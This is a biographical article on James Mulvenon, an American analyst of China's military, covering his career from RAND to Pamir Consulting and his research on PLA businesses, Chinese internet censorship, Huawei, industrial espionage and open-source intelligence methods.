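# James Mulvenon: professional biography of an American analyst of China's military and technology

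## Education and career, from UCLA to Pamir Consulting

James Mulvenon is an American political scientist and Chinese-language linguist who studies China's military and how China acquires foreign technology. Since the 1990s he has mainly studied the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. He worked first at RAND, a US research institute, and then at companies that analyse intelligence for the US government, where he built and ran teams of linguist-analysts, who analyse original-language sources for clients. By 2025 he had moved to Pamir Consulting, a Washington consultancy that advises firms on risk in China.

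Officials and reporters consult him because he reads Chinese, knows how the PLA organises its command networks and weapons research, and has followed Chinese hackers since the mid-1990s, a combination few people have. Much of his work is also open-source intelligence, drawn from public material such as tenders, patents and company records, so he can discuss it publicly, which analysts who work from secret reports mostly cannot. He has testified before Congress and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it. The Times of London interviewed him for an investigation of Chinese and Russian agents who pose as investors or romantic partners to get close to American technology workers. He told the paper that he had recently become a target himself, according to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*.

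Most of the facts about Mulvenon's career come from short biographies that he or his employers supplied to the hosts of hearings, lectures and webinars. These are probably reliable on degrees and job titles, which a host could easily check, but their praise deserves less weight. The Hertog Foundation, Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all call him "a leading international expert on Chinese cyber" matters, apparently copying the same description. Few of the biographies are dated, so the only evidence for the order of events is sometimes a small clue, such as the newest book in a list.

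### Michigan, Fudan, UCLA and RAND

Mulvenon graduated from Michigan in 1991 with a B.A. in China Studies, according to the University of Michigan, and spent 1991-92 at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he studied the history of the Communist Party. This was relevant to studying the Chinese military, since the PLA is the party's army. He then took an M.A. and a Ph.D. in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The Cyber Conflict Studies Association, a nonprofit he helped found, dates the doctorate to 1998 on its web page *James Mulvenon*. His dissertation, on the Chinese military's business empire, became the book *Soldiers of Fortune*.

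At RAND, he was a political scientist in the Washington office and deputy director of the Center for Asia-Pacific Policy. He probably held both posts in 2001 or soon after, because InfoconDB's *Dr. James Mulvenon*, an entry in a catalogue of talks at computer-security conferences, lists him in them when *Soldiers of Fortune* was his most recent book. His research there covered the PLA's command and communications systems, how China develops and buys weapons, and its doctrines for nuclear war and for attacks on computer networks. He also studied "patriotic hackers", private citizens who attack foreign computers in their country's name.

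His biographies do not give the years he joined and left RAND, but he had certainly left by about 2010, when he was a vice-president at the contractor Defense Group Inc. (DGI). He may have moved as early as 2004, but that date is at best a guess. It is based on a claim by SOSi (2021), which bought DGI in 2017, to have been a "thought leader" on China and other security questions "since 2004". SOSi was describing itself, though it may have taken the year from the history of the unit that Mulvenon ran.

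RAND is a nonprofit that does much of its work for the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, described "the essential role objective analysis plays in informing government decisions" in a statement (RAND, 2026). RAND publishes much of its research under the authors' names, with notes that a critic can follow, but Mulvenon's next employers worked differently.

### Defense Group Inc. and the contractor's trade

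DGI was a company in Vienna, Virginia, that served federal agencies and businesses. Washington Technology's *SOSi adds Defense Group Inc. in second intelligence market buy* (2017) lists its main services as cyber intelligence, data analytics and "foreign language exploitation", which means extracting usable information from foreign-language material. Mulvenon was vice-president of DGI's Intelligence Division and director of its Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), which did open-source research.

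A unit of this kind depends on contracts, largely from defense and intelligence agencies. For example, an agency may want to know which Chinese institutes are working on a certain type of radar but have too few people who can read technical Chinese. It can hire a company to search journals, tenders and company records and write up the findings, which the agency's own analysts can compare with secret reports. In its report on the sale of DGI, Inside Defense listed the major customers of New World Solutions, another intelligence contractor that SOSi had bought, as the National Ground Intelligence Center, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with maps and imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Private companies buy the same skills for other purposes. CIRA's services under SOSi included studies of supply-chain risk, background checks on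 prospective business partners and support for fraud investigations.

Analysts who read public documents need security clearances, the government's permission to see classified information, because their clients' questions are often secret. A list of what an American agency wants to find out about the PLA would be useful to Beijing because it would show what the US doesn't know. Analysts also waste less effort if they can see what the agency already knows. Clearances take time to obtain, so a company that employs cleared linguists can sell a scarce service. In a presentation to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, Peraton Labs, where Mulvenon later worked, reported that about half of its parent company's roughly 18,000 employees held clearances. About 16 percent had access to top-secret information of the most tightly held kind. The company had 70 secure facilities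 for such work, 17 of them still under construction.

Contract research differs from RAND's mostly in who can read it. A contractor's report normally goes only to the client. This makes Mulvenon's work harder to judge, because less of it is public from his years managing large research teams than from his years as a RAND author. Some contract work is published when the sponsor is a public body. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. James Mulvenon*, whose text came from him or the commission's staff, lists him as lead researcher, in about 2013, on a commission-sponsored study of cloud computing in China.

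During the DGI years he also worked to establish cyber conflict as an academic field. He was a founding member of the Cyber Conflict Studies Association, a nonprofit that promotes the study of cyber conflict in the United States. A biography from about 2010 lists him as its president, and he still held that office in about 2013. He later became chairman of the board and kept that post into his time at SOSi. The biographies do not say when the association was founded, and the more recent ones, from 2022 and 2025, do not mention it, so it is unclear how long he remained chairman. His other affiliations were more typical of a Washington China specialist. He was a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations from 1999 to 2004 and a member of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

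### SOSi, and what became of CIRA

On September 11, 2017, SOS International, known as SOSi, announced that it had bought DGI. SOSi was founded in 1989 and is based in Reston, Virginia. Inside Defense reported that it had nearly $300 million in annual sales in late 2017 and 1,300 employees after its next acquisition. Its chief executive, Julian Setian, said in the announcement that the purchase "deepens our access into key intelligence community agencies" (SOSi, 2017). In such a deal, the buyer gets analysts and software, as well as standing with customers who are hard to reach from outside.

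Mulvenon presumably moved to SOSi with DGI in 2017, but this is not explicit in any of his biographies, and he could have moved separately. His first known title there was general manager of the Special Programs Division, which appears in another of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biographies, undated but probably from a hearing in March 2018. He was later director of intelligence integration, a title he still held in January 2022.

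The size of his team gives some idea of how the business grew, although each figure is his own or his employer's:

- About 2010, at DGI: "nearly twenty" cleared linguist-analysts, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. James Mulvenon*, where the newest publication is from 2010.
- Later in the DGI years: "nearly forty", according to the Cyber Conflict Studies Association.
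- About 2018, at SOSi: again "nearly forty", in the biography that probably accompanied the March 2018 hearing.
- Probably before September 2020: "nearly fifty", in the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies biography, which omits a book of that month that later ones include.
- January 2022: "more than forty-five", along with ten cleared software developers, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *James Mulvenon*.

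The team roughly doubled at DGI and then grew slowly. Its size is given as "nearly forty" both before and after the change of employer, which suggests that much the same group may have carried on under a new name, though his SOSi biographies credit him with recruiting and training the team there. The list of languages from about 2018 includes Arabic, Dari, Pashto and Urdu, but the January 2022 list has only Chinese, Russian, Korean and Farsi. By then the work had also widened beyond reading and writing reports to "collection, analysis, and operations support".

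SOSi "formally announced the opening" of CIRA on September 16, 2021, with Mulvenon as director. Yet he had been running a unit of that name at DGI more than a decade earlier, and in the same announcement SOSi promoted a 2020 CIRA report on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The 2021 opening presumably gave a public face to a group that already existed. SOSi offered its services to the US government and Fortune 500 companies, saying the analysts had clearances and advanced degrees.

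The announcement also tied the center to Exovera, a wholly owned technology subsidiary of SOSi. Exovera made the software CIRA's analysts used to collect and sort data, and the analysts told its engineers what worked. Setian had made the business case for this in 2020, when SOSi reorganised its intelligence and defense technology units. He said in GovConWire's *SOSi Consolidates Defense IT, Intelligence Solutions Units* (2020) that the lines between analytic services and technologies were "continuously blurring" as customers adopted cloud computing and AI. A company can sell the same software to more customers without having to hire more analysts.

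The center gradually became part of the software company, Exovera. It still belonged directly to SOSi in November 2021, when it held a conference on the Chinese Communist Party's centenary with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In March 2022 SOSi announced a new chief executive for Exovera, a former executive of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. By May 2023 CIRA was part of Exovera, according to a press release from the technology firm Enveil, and the center's web pages now carry Exovera's name. On those pages Exovera calls CIRA "a leading national security think tank". The label fits loosely, since CIRA, unlike the nonprofit RAND, belongs to a company that sells its research along with a data platform called exoINSIGHT. In May 2026 SOSi was marketing that platform under its own name, with more than five billion records on China, Russia, Iran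 and other subjects, according to Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference data that had just become its partner. Mulvenon had left some time before.

### Peraton Labs and Pamir Consulting

After SOSi he went to Peraton Labs, the research arm of the contractor Peraton, which works on cybersecurity, communications and electronic warfare, among other things. The evidence for this job is an undated Hertog Foundation page that lists him as "an analysis director" there and SOSi as his previous employer. He was still at SOSi in January 2022 and was at Pamir in 2025, so his time at Peraton Labs fell within the roughly three years between, but the exact dates are unknown.

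Unlike DGI and SOSi, Pamir is a risk-management consultancy. It helps American companies with operations or investments in China understand whom they are dealing with and what they might lose. It also advises universities on research security, particularly on NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum that requires institutions with federal research money to tighten their rules on disclosing foreign ties and to run research-security programmes. Many of its staff came from government. Its president, Thys DeBruyn, was a senior CIA officer, and Alan Kohler, who joined to lead the university work, had been assistant director of the FBI's counterintelligence division, according to Brilliance Security Magazine's *FBI veteran joins Pamir Consulting to Safeguard Billions of Dollars*, which reprints the firm's press release.

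The firm does not tell its clients to leave China. In that release DeBruyn said that investing there "provides many benefits – but it also comes with risk", and Pamir's income depends on both the benefits and the risk. Mulvenon's recent public statements describe dangers that his employer sells advice about. This is a possible source of bias, but it does not make the statements wrong, and Pamir presumably hired him because he knows about those dangers.

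Sources differ on Mulvenon's title at Pamir. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed him in 2025 as chief intelligence officer, and Ynetnews used the same title. The cover of *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written statement to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee dated December 2, 2025, lists him as "VP, Intelligence". That statement is the latest dated evidence of his position. The two titles could refer to the same job, or his title could have changed during the year.

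## Research on the Chinese army's businesses and the internet

Much of what Mulvenon published in his RAND years concerns how the PLA gets money and technology from the civilian economy. He wrote first about the money in *Soldiers of Fortune* (2001), a book based on his dissertation. It traces the army's business empire from 1978, when China began its market reforms, to 1998, when the party leadership ordered the army out of commerce. Some biographies date the book to 2000 and name Routledge, which now sells it, as the publisher, but a Norwegian library record lists M.E. Sharpe and 2001. The earlier date may come from booksellers, since one German listing dates the Routledge hardback to April 2000.

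### Why the army went into business

Chinese armies had often fed themselves. Imperial garrisons farmed the land around their camps, and one of Mao Zedong's guerrilla brigades farmed, made simple goods and grew opium. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, revived the practice to save money. According to a review by Joseph Fewsmith (2002), the argument in *Soldiers of Fortune* was that the military's share of the budget, about 17 percent, left too little for economic development, and that Deng also thought the army bloated and wasteful. He sought to cut its budget, put it last among his "four modernizations" and told it to cover more of its own needs. In 1983 he allowed it to take up many kinds of production.

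Army units had advantages over ordinary companies. Mulvenon (2001) explained in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations* that the label "military enterprise" brought lower taxes and easier access to transport and raw materials. In the 1980s many goods in China also had two prices, a lower one inside the state plan and a higher one outside it, and the army could make an easy profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. The military was also deeply involved in smuggling in 1985, when some units brought cars, televisions and video recorders from Hainan island to the mainland. The profits of military enterprises grew 700 percent between 1985 and 1990.

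The army's holdings ranged from farms and small factories to consumer goods, property and hotels. Green Left's *Jiang's salvo against Chinese military businesses* cites a 1998 press report that the military owned the five-star Palace Hotel in Beijing. In telecommunications, the army could sell access to radio frequencies it controlled for national security reasons. Three of the ten largest pager companies in Guangzhou belonged to the air force, the provincial military district and a subsidiary of the defense-industry commission. A Hong Kong businessman who ran paging ventures with PLA units estimated that such units had signed up about a quarter of China's 36 million pager subscribers.

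Some of the profit made up for tight budgets, and some raised the living standards of soldiers and their families. In early 1993 the military reported that its business earnings could cover a fifth of its budget shortfall. Local units controlled the money fairly directly, and the businesses were the main source of income, legal and illegal, for many logistics officers and regional commands.

The leadership tried several times to curb corruption in the army's businesses without giving up the revenue. After the army suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the leadership cut the number of military-owned companies by 88 percent by the end of 1990. But the military backed Deng's renewed push for market reform in 1992, and its business activity grew again, along with corruption. The leadership then merged companies into large conglomerates that headquarters could monitor more easily. Mulvenon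 concluded that an army could not keep corruption in its businesses from affecting its professional life, and that the corruption was depriving the PLA of much of the benefit of modernization.

### The 1998 order

On July 22, 1998, Jiang Zemin, the party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, told the army to stop all commercial activity. The leadership had decided a year earlier that the ban would start in 2000, but Jiang brought the date forward. State television showed him that evening flanked by the army's top generals.

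Mulvenon disagreed with Hong Kong newspapers that described a clash between the party and its army over the order to leave business. He argued that the senior generals were tired of corruption and largely supported the order, while the resistance came from the logistics officers and regional commands that stood to lose income. His article draws on Chinese state media, the Hong Kong press and interviews in Beijing, but this claim depends heavily on the interviews, mostly with unnamed people. Officers had reason to play down a quarrel with the party. Still, the quarrel that followed was mostly about the price of leaving, which fits his account better than a revolt against leaving at all.

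The army was to hand its companies to local governments without payment and get a larger budget in return. One press report put the compensation at 50 billion yuan, but the 1999 budget reportedly contained only about 3 billion. Mulvenon attributed the low figure to the army's own accounts. The army had long understated its profits to reduce its taxes, and it had told the premier, Zhu Rongji, that its businesses earned only 3.5 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion. According to Mulvenon's interviews, the dispute eased only after the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia during NATO's war there in May 1999, when the leadership was planning its long-term budget and became more generous.

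The book reports that by the end of 1998 the army and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, had transferred 2,937 firms to local governments and closed 3,928. Mulvenon judged the withdrawal largely successful. The army kept farms and small enterprises that supplement soldiers' incomes, but he expected profit and international trade to lose their importance to it.

The army's divestiture of its businesses had many exceptions. In Guangdong, the military apparently gave one telecommunications company to the province in name only. An audit in early 1999 found that the army had held back about 15 percent of its businesses, and a significant number of firms reportedly went to officers' relatives or to former officers. Mulvenon also cited a *Far Eastern Economic Review* report that 23 company executives with the rank of major-general or above had fled abroad. Because a count of transferred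 firms doesn't show who still controlled them, the evidence probably supports saying only that the army "largely" gave up its businesses.

Fewsmith, who taught at Boston University, accepted that verdict, describing the withdrawal as "good, but not perfect". He called Mulvenon "an experienced guide" and disputed none of the figures. However, he pointed out that the book does not cover arms sales abroad, another business in which PLA companies had acted on their own.

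### Dissidents online

Mulvenon next studied the internet, which some Western observers expected to weaken authoritarian governments. *You've Got Dissent!* (2002), a RAND study he wrote with Michael Chase, examined how Chinese dissidents used the internet and how the state responded. They interviewed officials in Washington and Beijing, dissidents, human-rights advocates and members of Falungong, a meditation movement that China banned in 1999. They also did fieldwork in several Chinese cities and read hundreds of Chinese-language websites, chat rooms and bulletin boards.

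One of Mulvenon's biographies at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls this study the first technical and policy analysis of Chinese internet censorship, which is true at most in a narrow sense. The study's footnotes list earlier work on how China controlled the internet, including a 2001 article by Eric Harwit and Duncan Clark on political control of networks and content.

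The internet helped dissidents mainly by letting people inside China reach each other, exiles and foreign supporters faster than before. A local case could become national or even international news. Chase and Mulvenon describe a protest on April 25, 1999, when between 10,000 and 15,000 Falungong followers gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing. They had organised it over the internet and by mobile phone, and by all accounts the government had no warning. Older tools remained useful. Frank Lu, an activist in Hong Kong who tracked arrests and workers' protests, faxed handwritten press releases to the foreign media.

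The state's technical countermeasures included controlling internet access and routinely blocking proxy sites, which fetch forbidden pages for users. The authorities also used the internet to watch activists, according to AP's *Rand: China Uses Web to Squelch Activists*. But Chase and Mulvenon found that the response was mostly traditional. After the Falungong protest, the police investigated for about two months and then reportedly arrested hundreds of key members in a single night, while the party ran a propaganda campaign against the movement. Harsh rules on improper internet use frightened users and led internet companies, which needed good relations with the government to make money, to censor themselves. This self-censorship saved the state some of the work of finding and removing material.

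Few Chinese were online at the time. The official count was 33.7 million users in January 2002, up from 2.1 million three years earlier, though industry experts questioned the state internet centre's counting methods. More than two-thirds of users were 30 or younger, over 60 percent had been to college and only 1.9 percent were farmers. Chase and Mulvenon thought this group was too narrow for a mass movement. They noted that the 1989 protests had drawn on similar people and failed, and that young users were becoming strongly nationalistic.

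They judged that the state was winning for the time being and that no organisation in China could challenge the party, but that its opponents might gain the advantage over time. Mulvenon told AP there had been "a lot of very loose talk" about the internet bringing down authoritarian regimes, and that Beijing had proved "surprisingly nimble". The short-term judgment has held up well, but the longer-term possibility they raised has not come true so far. Internet use has since spread to most of the population, removing the obstacle they described, yet the party remains in power and its censorship is far more extensive than in 2002.

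### The "digital triangle"

*A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (Medeiros, Cliff and colleagues, 2005), which Mulvenon wrote with three RAND colleagues for the US Air Force, covered both the army's business dealings and its communications technology. They argued that the Western view of China's arms industry as weak and inefficient, common among researchers since the early 1980s, was out of date for some sectors. Shipbuilding and information technology had improved a great deal, and missile-making had picked up since 2000, while military aviation still lagged.

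The chapter on information technology describes a "digital triangle" of commercial technology companies, state research institutes with their funding programmes, and the PLA. The study's four authors share credit for all of it, but Mulvenon probably did much of the work on this chapter, which cites *Soldiers of Fortune* and continues its story past 1998. He had also co-edited three RAND collections on the PLA: *The People's Liberation Army in the Information Age* (1999, with Richard H. Yang), and *Seeking Truth from Facts* (2001) and *A Poverty of Riches* (2003), both with Andrew N. D. Yang. The chapter draws on his essay in the last of these about the PLA's command and communications systems.

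Before the 1998 order, the army got technology partly through companies it owned. One of them, China Electronic Systems Engineering Corporation, belonged to the PLA's General Staff Department, built commercial networks and served as a front for acquiring foreign equipment. Under the newer arrangement, the army no longer needed to own its suppliers. State institutes and research programmes helped fund and staff private companies, state banks gave them credit, and the companies competed for customers in China and abroad. Foreign firms such as Motorola shared technology with them, hoping to enter the Chinese market. The PLA could then buy routers, switches and fibre-optic equipment that commercial competition had already improved, and it had privileged access as a customer and research partner.

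These companies also didn't have the outdated plants and excess workers of the old arms factories, which the state hesitated to close for fear of unrest. The RAND team therefore doubted that the aviation industry, for example, could simply copy the model. They thought better networks had probably made the PLA's communications more secure, but that nobody could be certain how much the networks would help in combat until there was a war.

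### The claim about Huawei

The RAND report's main example was Huawei, already China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. The report said Huawei "maintains deep ties with the Chinese military", which it described as the company's customer, political patron and research partner. It also identified Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as a former director of the General Staff Department's Information Engineering Academy, which did telecommunications research for the PLA.

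The evidence they gave for this was thin. Company sources told them that military customers accounted for 1 percent of sales, while interviews in Beijing suggested 5 to 6 percent. Huawei's 2002 sales were just over $3 billion, so military sales would have been about $30 million by the first estimate and $150-180 million by the second. They cited no source for Ren's post at the academy, and they named no joint research project with the PLA in their profile of Huawei. They also listed the members of an alliance of technology firms formed in 2003 to sell to the Chinese military. The list includes Huawei's rivals ZTE and Datang but not Huawei.

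Huawei has long rejected such claims. In *Huawei open letter*, deputy chairman Ken Hu (2011) responded to allegations of military ties without mentioning the RAND study. He said the allegations rested only on Ren's past service. According to Hu, Ren joined the army's Engineering Corps in 1974 to help build a chemical-fibre factory, rose to a deputy director's job that carried no military rank, and left in 1983 when the government disbanded the corps. Hu added that Huawei had only ever offered equipment built to civilian standards.

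In January 2019 Ren partly conceded the point about customers, telling reporters that Huawei did no research with the military but perhaps sold it "a small amount of civilian equipment" (Taipei Times, 2019). That is compatible with the 1 percent figure, and it also fits the RAND argument, since the digital triangle was about the army buying civilian products. His denial of joint research looked weaker a few months later, when Mcmorrow (2019) reported in *Huawei staff pair up with Chinese military on research* that Huawei employees had carried out research with military scientists. This is evidence of contact, but work by individual employees does not by itself make the company the army's partner.

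The claim about Ren's career has held up least well. In 2018, *Much ado about Huawei (part 1)*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's online magazine, The Strategist, said that Ren "is known" to have run the academy, and linked him through it to Chinese signals intelligence. Its source was the RAND study. In April 2019 the magazine removed the passage and said that no public information confirmed the claim. The rest of the article still described Huawei's links to the PLA as close and often opaque, and cited other evidence for them.

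Colin Hawes, a scholar of Chinese corporate law in Sydney, counts the RAND study among the "early blows" in a campaign against Huawei and points out that the US Air Force paid for it (Hawes 2022, *Huawei*). The funding is a reason to check the study's claims carefully, but it does not show that they are false. *'Framing' Chinese hi-tech firms* (Hawes 2015) gives a more specific reason for caution. It traces the accusation that Huawei had supplied Saddam Hussein's Iraq to reporters who confused the company with Hua-Mei. Hua-Mei was a joint business of an American company and a firm that Chinese military personnel controlled. US senators were still repeating the mistake about ten years later.

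## Work on technology espionage for government clients

At RAND, Mulvenon studied how technology moved from Chinese companies into the army. His next large project was about how China gets technology from abroad. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), which he wrote with William Hannas and Anna Puglisi, covers the whole range of methods, from reading foreign journals to breaking into foreign computers. Mulvenon was then at the contractor DGI, while Hannas and Puglisi worked for the US government. Hannas has a doctorate in Asian languages, and Puglisi had studied China's science policy as a visiting scholar at Nankai University. All three trained as Chinese linguists, and they relied mainly on Chinese-language sources, both official and private.

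### The system in the 2013 book

Much of the collection that *Chinese Industrial Espionage* describes is legal. China has a large organisation for collecting published foreign research, and two of its specialists, Hou Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, explained the work in a manual that went on public sale in Beijing in 1991. They advised collectors to gather public material "a drop at a time" until the outlines of a secret appeared, and to watch for documents that American agencies had declassified by mistake. Arturo Munoz, who reviewed the book in 2015 for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that one Chinese library service offered about 11 million foreign patents. Beijing also encourages multinational companies to do research in China, as Microsoft does, and about 440,000 foreign experts worked there each year, half of them from the West and Japan.

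Other transfers look lawful but get little scrutiny. A centre in Washington, for example, looked for new American technology, found customers for it in China and worked out how to pass it on cheaply. Another group, in McLean, Virginia, kept a database of Chinese scholars in the United States to match their skills to the needs of Chinese industry. An engineer who gives a guest lecture in China usually breaks no law, but it could be a crime if the lecture included an employer's secret designs, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did.

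The illegal methods are hacking and spying by human agents. Hannas and his co-authors rejected some popular beliefs about China's human spying, such as that it relies on crowds of amateur collectors and prefers agents of Chinese descent. They argued that Chinese intelligence officers pay for secrets as other services do, and that China wants many more non-Chinese agents but has failed to recruit them. Munoz thought they had overcorrected, citing senior FBI officers quoted in David Wise's book *Tiger Trap* who said that China also coaxes secrets out of ordinary scientists and business travellers in meetings supposedly held to exchange ideas.

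The book's central claim is that all these methods form one system, which the state plans and supports, and that "there is nothing like it in the world". The evidence for state planning is strong, because Chinese policy documents lay out the projects and the Chinese media discuss them. Munoz called the book's title misleading because so much of the book concerns open activity. The policy documents, however, are better evidence of officials' aims than of their results. Associations that depend on official favour also have a reason to exaggerate how much technology they have sent to China. Hannas and his co-authors report that many students who returned to China struggled with its bureaucracy, widespread academic plagiarism and high rents.

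### Stolen designs and working weapons

The book also claims that China turns what it acquires into weapons and competitive goods, and so can "leapfrog" countries that paid for the original research. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2015) doubted this in an article for *International Security* and a policy brief based on it. He accepted the strong evidence of aggressive Chinese hacking. But in a short version of the argument for HuffPost, *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust*, he wrote that China "struggles to convert even legitimately obtained foreign data into competitive advantage", and that making sense of petabytes of stolen files is harder still. Andrea and Mauro Gilli later argued in the same journal as Lindsay's article that modern weapons are too complex to copy from stolen plans without much of the experience and industrial base that produced the originals.

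If Lindsay is right, it is doubtful that China's gains were "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", as the book calls them, quoting a director of the National Security Agency. A company still has its design after someone copies it, and it loses sales only if a rival can make something from the copy, which Lindsay thought China found difficult. He went further and concluded that China had more to fear from American cyber operations than the United States had from Chinese ones. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, challenged him in *Debating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015).

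Mulvenon's best reply to Lindsay came in 2022, when he told the Senate Intelligence Committee about China's "talent programs", which offer researchers abroad money to work in China or share what they know. He counted more than 500, at national, provincial and city level. The programs put Chinese engineers in touch with people who can explain what stolen blueprints or source code leave out, which he compared to filling in "the mortar between the bricks". Mulvenon thus accepted Lindsay's point that files are not enough, and described how China tries to get the missing knowledge.

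He had already acknowledged the difficulty in *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, which was published in September 2020 with a 2021 copyright date. Hannas edited the book with Didi Kirsten Tatlow of the German Council on Foreign Relations, and Mulvenon wrote or co-wrote three of its 18 chapters. In one, *Targeting Defense Technologies*, he and Zhang rank military improvement as a close second to economic growth among China's reasons for collecting foreign technology. They trace the military motive to the shock of the 1991 Gulf War, the dispute over Taiwan and China's growing interests around the world. They also say that the PLA and its suppliers faced "significant structural impediments" from the 1990s on.

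China made a great deal of progress despite those impediments. In another chapter of the volume, *The People's Liberation Army and Foreign Technology*, Kania and Wood (2020) point to the advanced fighters, missiles and ships that the PLA has recently deployed, and say that foreign technology contributed significantly to its modernization. Difficulty absorbing foreign technology therefore seems more likely to slow China's progress than to stop it. But the new weapons alone don't show how much of their technology was stolen and how much came from legal purchases or China's own research, so they can't be used to measure the value of the spying.

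Mulvenon has doubts about China's ability to invent. He told the senators that on his last visit to China he had found a whole section of a bookstore with titles like "Where is China's Steve Jobs?" In his view, the country's politics, courts and weak protection of intellectual property discourage mavericks.

### Suspicion of scientists of Chinese origin

An account that puts student groups, alumni associations and professional societies in the same system as spies can make any Chinese scientist look like a possible agent. Some of the best evidence on whether this happens comes from prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. For *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, the lawyer Andrew Kim examined court documents from a random sample of 136 cases with 187 defendants, charged between 1997 and 2015. He found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were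 twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races, though he acknowledged that some of the disparities might have benign causes.

Mulvenon answered Kim at length in the 2020 volume, in his chapter *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*. He criticised Kim's methods and data and concluded that "nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable" in these cases. On this view, a defendant's Chinese citizenship matters, rather than his ancestry, because China's government can reward or pressure its citizens.

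A year later Kim published a larger study with the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covered 190 cases and 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020, according to Lew's South China Morning Post article, *US espionage prosecutions 'discriminatory' against Chinese and Asian defendants*. The Committee of 100 (2021) reported that defendants with Chinese or other Asian names received punishments twice as severe as those with Western names, and that one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. Guo (2021) reported in MIT Technology Review that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted.

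Mulvenon's point about nationality has some force, because a name does not show whether a defendant is a Chinese citizen or an American. Nationality could explain why more people with Chinese names face charges, but it does not easily explain why a smaller share of them are convicted. If prosecutors applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, the conviction rates should be closer. However, court records do not show whether a defendant was innocent, and prosecutors sometimes drop a case for other reasons, such as to keep secrets out of court. The "one in three" figure is therefore uncertain, but the gap in convictions is a reason for concern.

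The 2013 book offers a partial defence. It describes Chinese officials appealing to ethnic loyalty, including one office that spoke of people "who live abroad but whose hearts and minds belong to China". Reporting such an appeal does not imply that the people it targets respond to it. Still, an investigator who has read many pages about these groups may find it hard to distinguish the appeal from the response, and membership in an alumni association is very weak evidence of anything.

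The choice of countermeasures raises the same problem. In *Mitigation Efforts to Date*, the third of his chapters, Mulvenon, Tatlow and Joske distinguish narrow measures, such as screening Chinese investments in critical infrastructure, from broader ones that push back against political influence and social and professional networks. Screening requires a judgment about a deal, while acting against a network affects all its members, including those who have done nothing wrong.

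### Working from Chinese public records

Mulvenon explained his method in a written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Threats to US National Security* (2022). The cover is dated March 11, 2022, apparently by mistake, since the committee's official record, *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022), shows that he testified on May 11.

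He told the committee that China publishes most, if not all, of its national economic and technology strategies and the plans for carrying them out, including those for military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and defense industries and research. To find out what happens in practice, his analysts use procurement tenders, company and investment records, patents, court cases, technical articles and résumés. Almost all of this material is in Chinese, which he called China's "first layer of crypto".

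The records are most useful in combination. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a private electronics firm supplies the PLA. A tender can show what a military laboratory wanted to buy, and the award notice may name the firm as the winner. Company records list the firm's owners and directors, and investment records may show money from a state fund. If the firm shares a patent with a military institute, the two have probably worked together. A court judgment can reveal a contract that neither side announced, and an engineer's résumé may list an earlier job on a weapons programme.

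Each record can also mislead, since a firm can win a tender and never deliver, many patents never become products, and people exaggerate on their résumés. An analyst who looks only for military ties will probably find some at any large Chinese technology company, because the state is involved in so much of the economy. The analyst needs to compare the company with similar ones to know whether the ties mean much.

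Mulvenon said that China's Data Security Law, which took effect in 2021, had made these databases harder to reach from abroad, so analysts needed "more sophisticated methods". They already had to search without alerting the people they were studying. He told the senators that plans also tend to disappear from the Chinese internet once they get too much attention in English. But he maintained that nearly all the information the US government needed was still available from open sources.

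That may be too optimistic. At the same hearing he described how Chinese regulators show a foreign company's representatives a draft rule, then take it back because it is unpublished. The company has to obey a rule that isn't in any database. Nobody can tell from open sources alone how common this is, and Chinese officials who know that foreigners are reading have good reason to write less down.

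China does similar work on a much larger scale. Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the committee that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing open sources on science and technology. He knew of no comparable effort in the US government.

### The report on SMIC

In August 2020, SOSi published a report on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Roslyn Layton, a policy writer who supports restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, credits the research to Mulvenon and a team of about 30 linguists who searched the Chinese web. According to CIRA, SOSi's research unit, the main finding was that SMIC had several kinds of ties to China's defense sector, including a continuing relationship with CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics.

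On September 5 the Washington Post cited the report in a story that SOSi reposted. The story was about the Pentagon's proposal to put SMIC on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Companies need a license to sell American technology to a firm on that list. SMIC replied the same day, in *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media* (2020), that it had always complied with the law wherever it did business. On September 28 it added, in its *Clarification Announcement* (2020), that it made chips and provided services only for civilian and commercial users.

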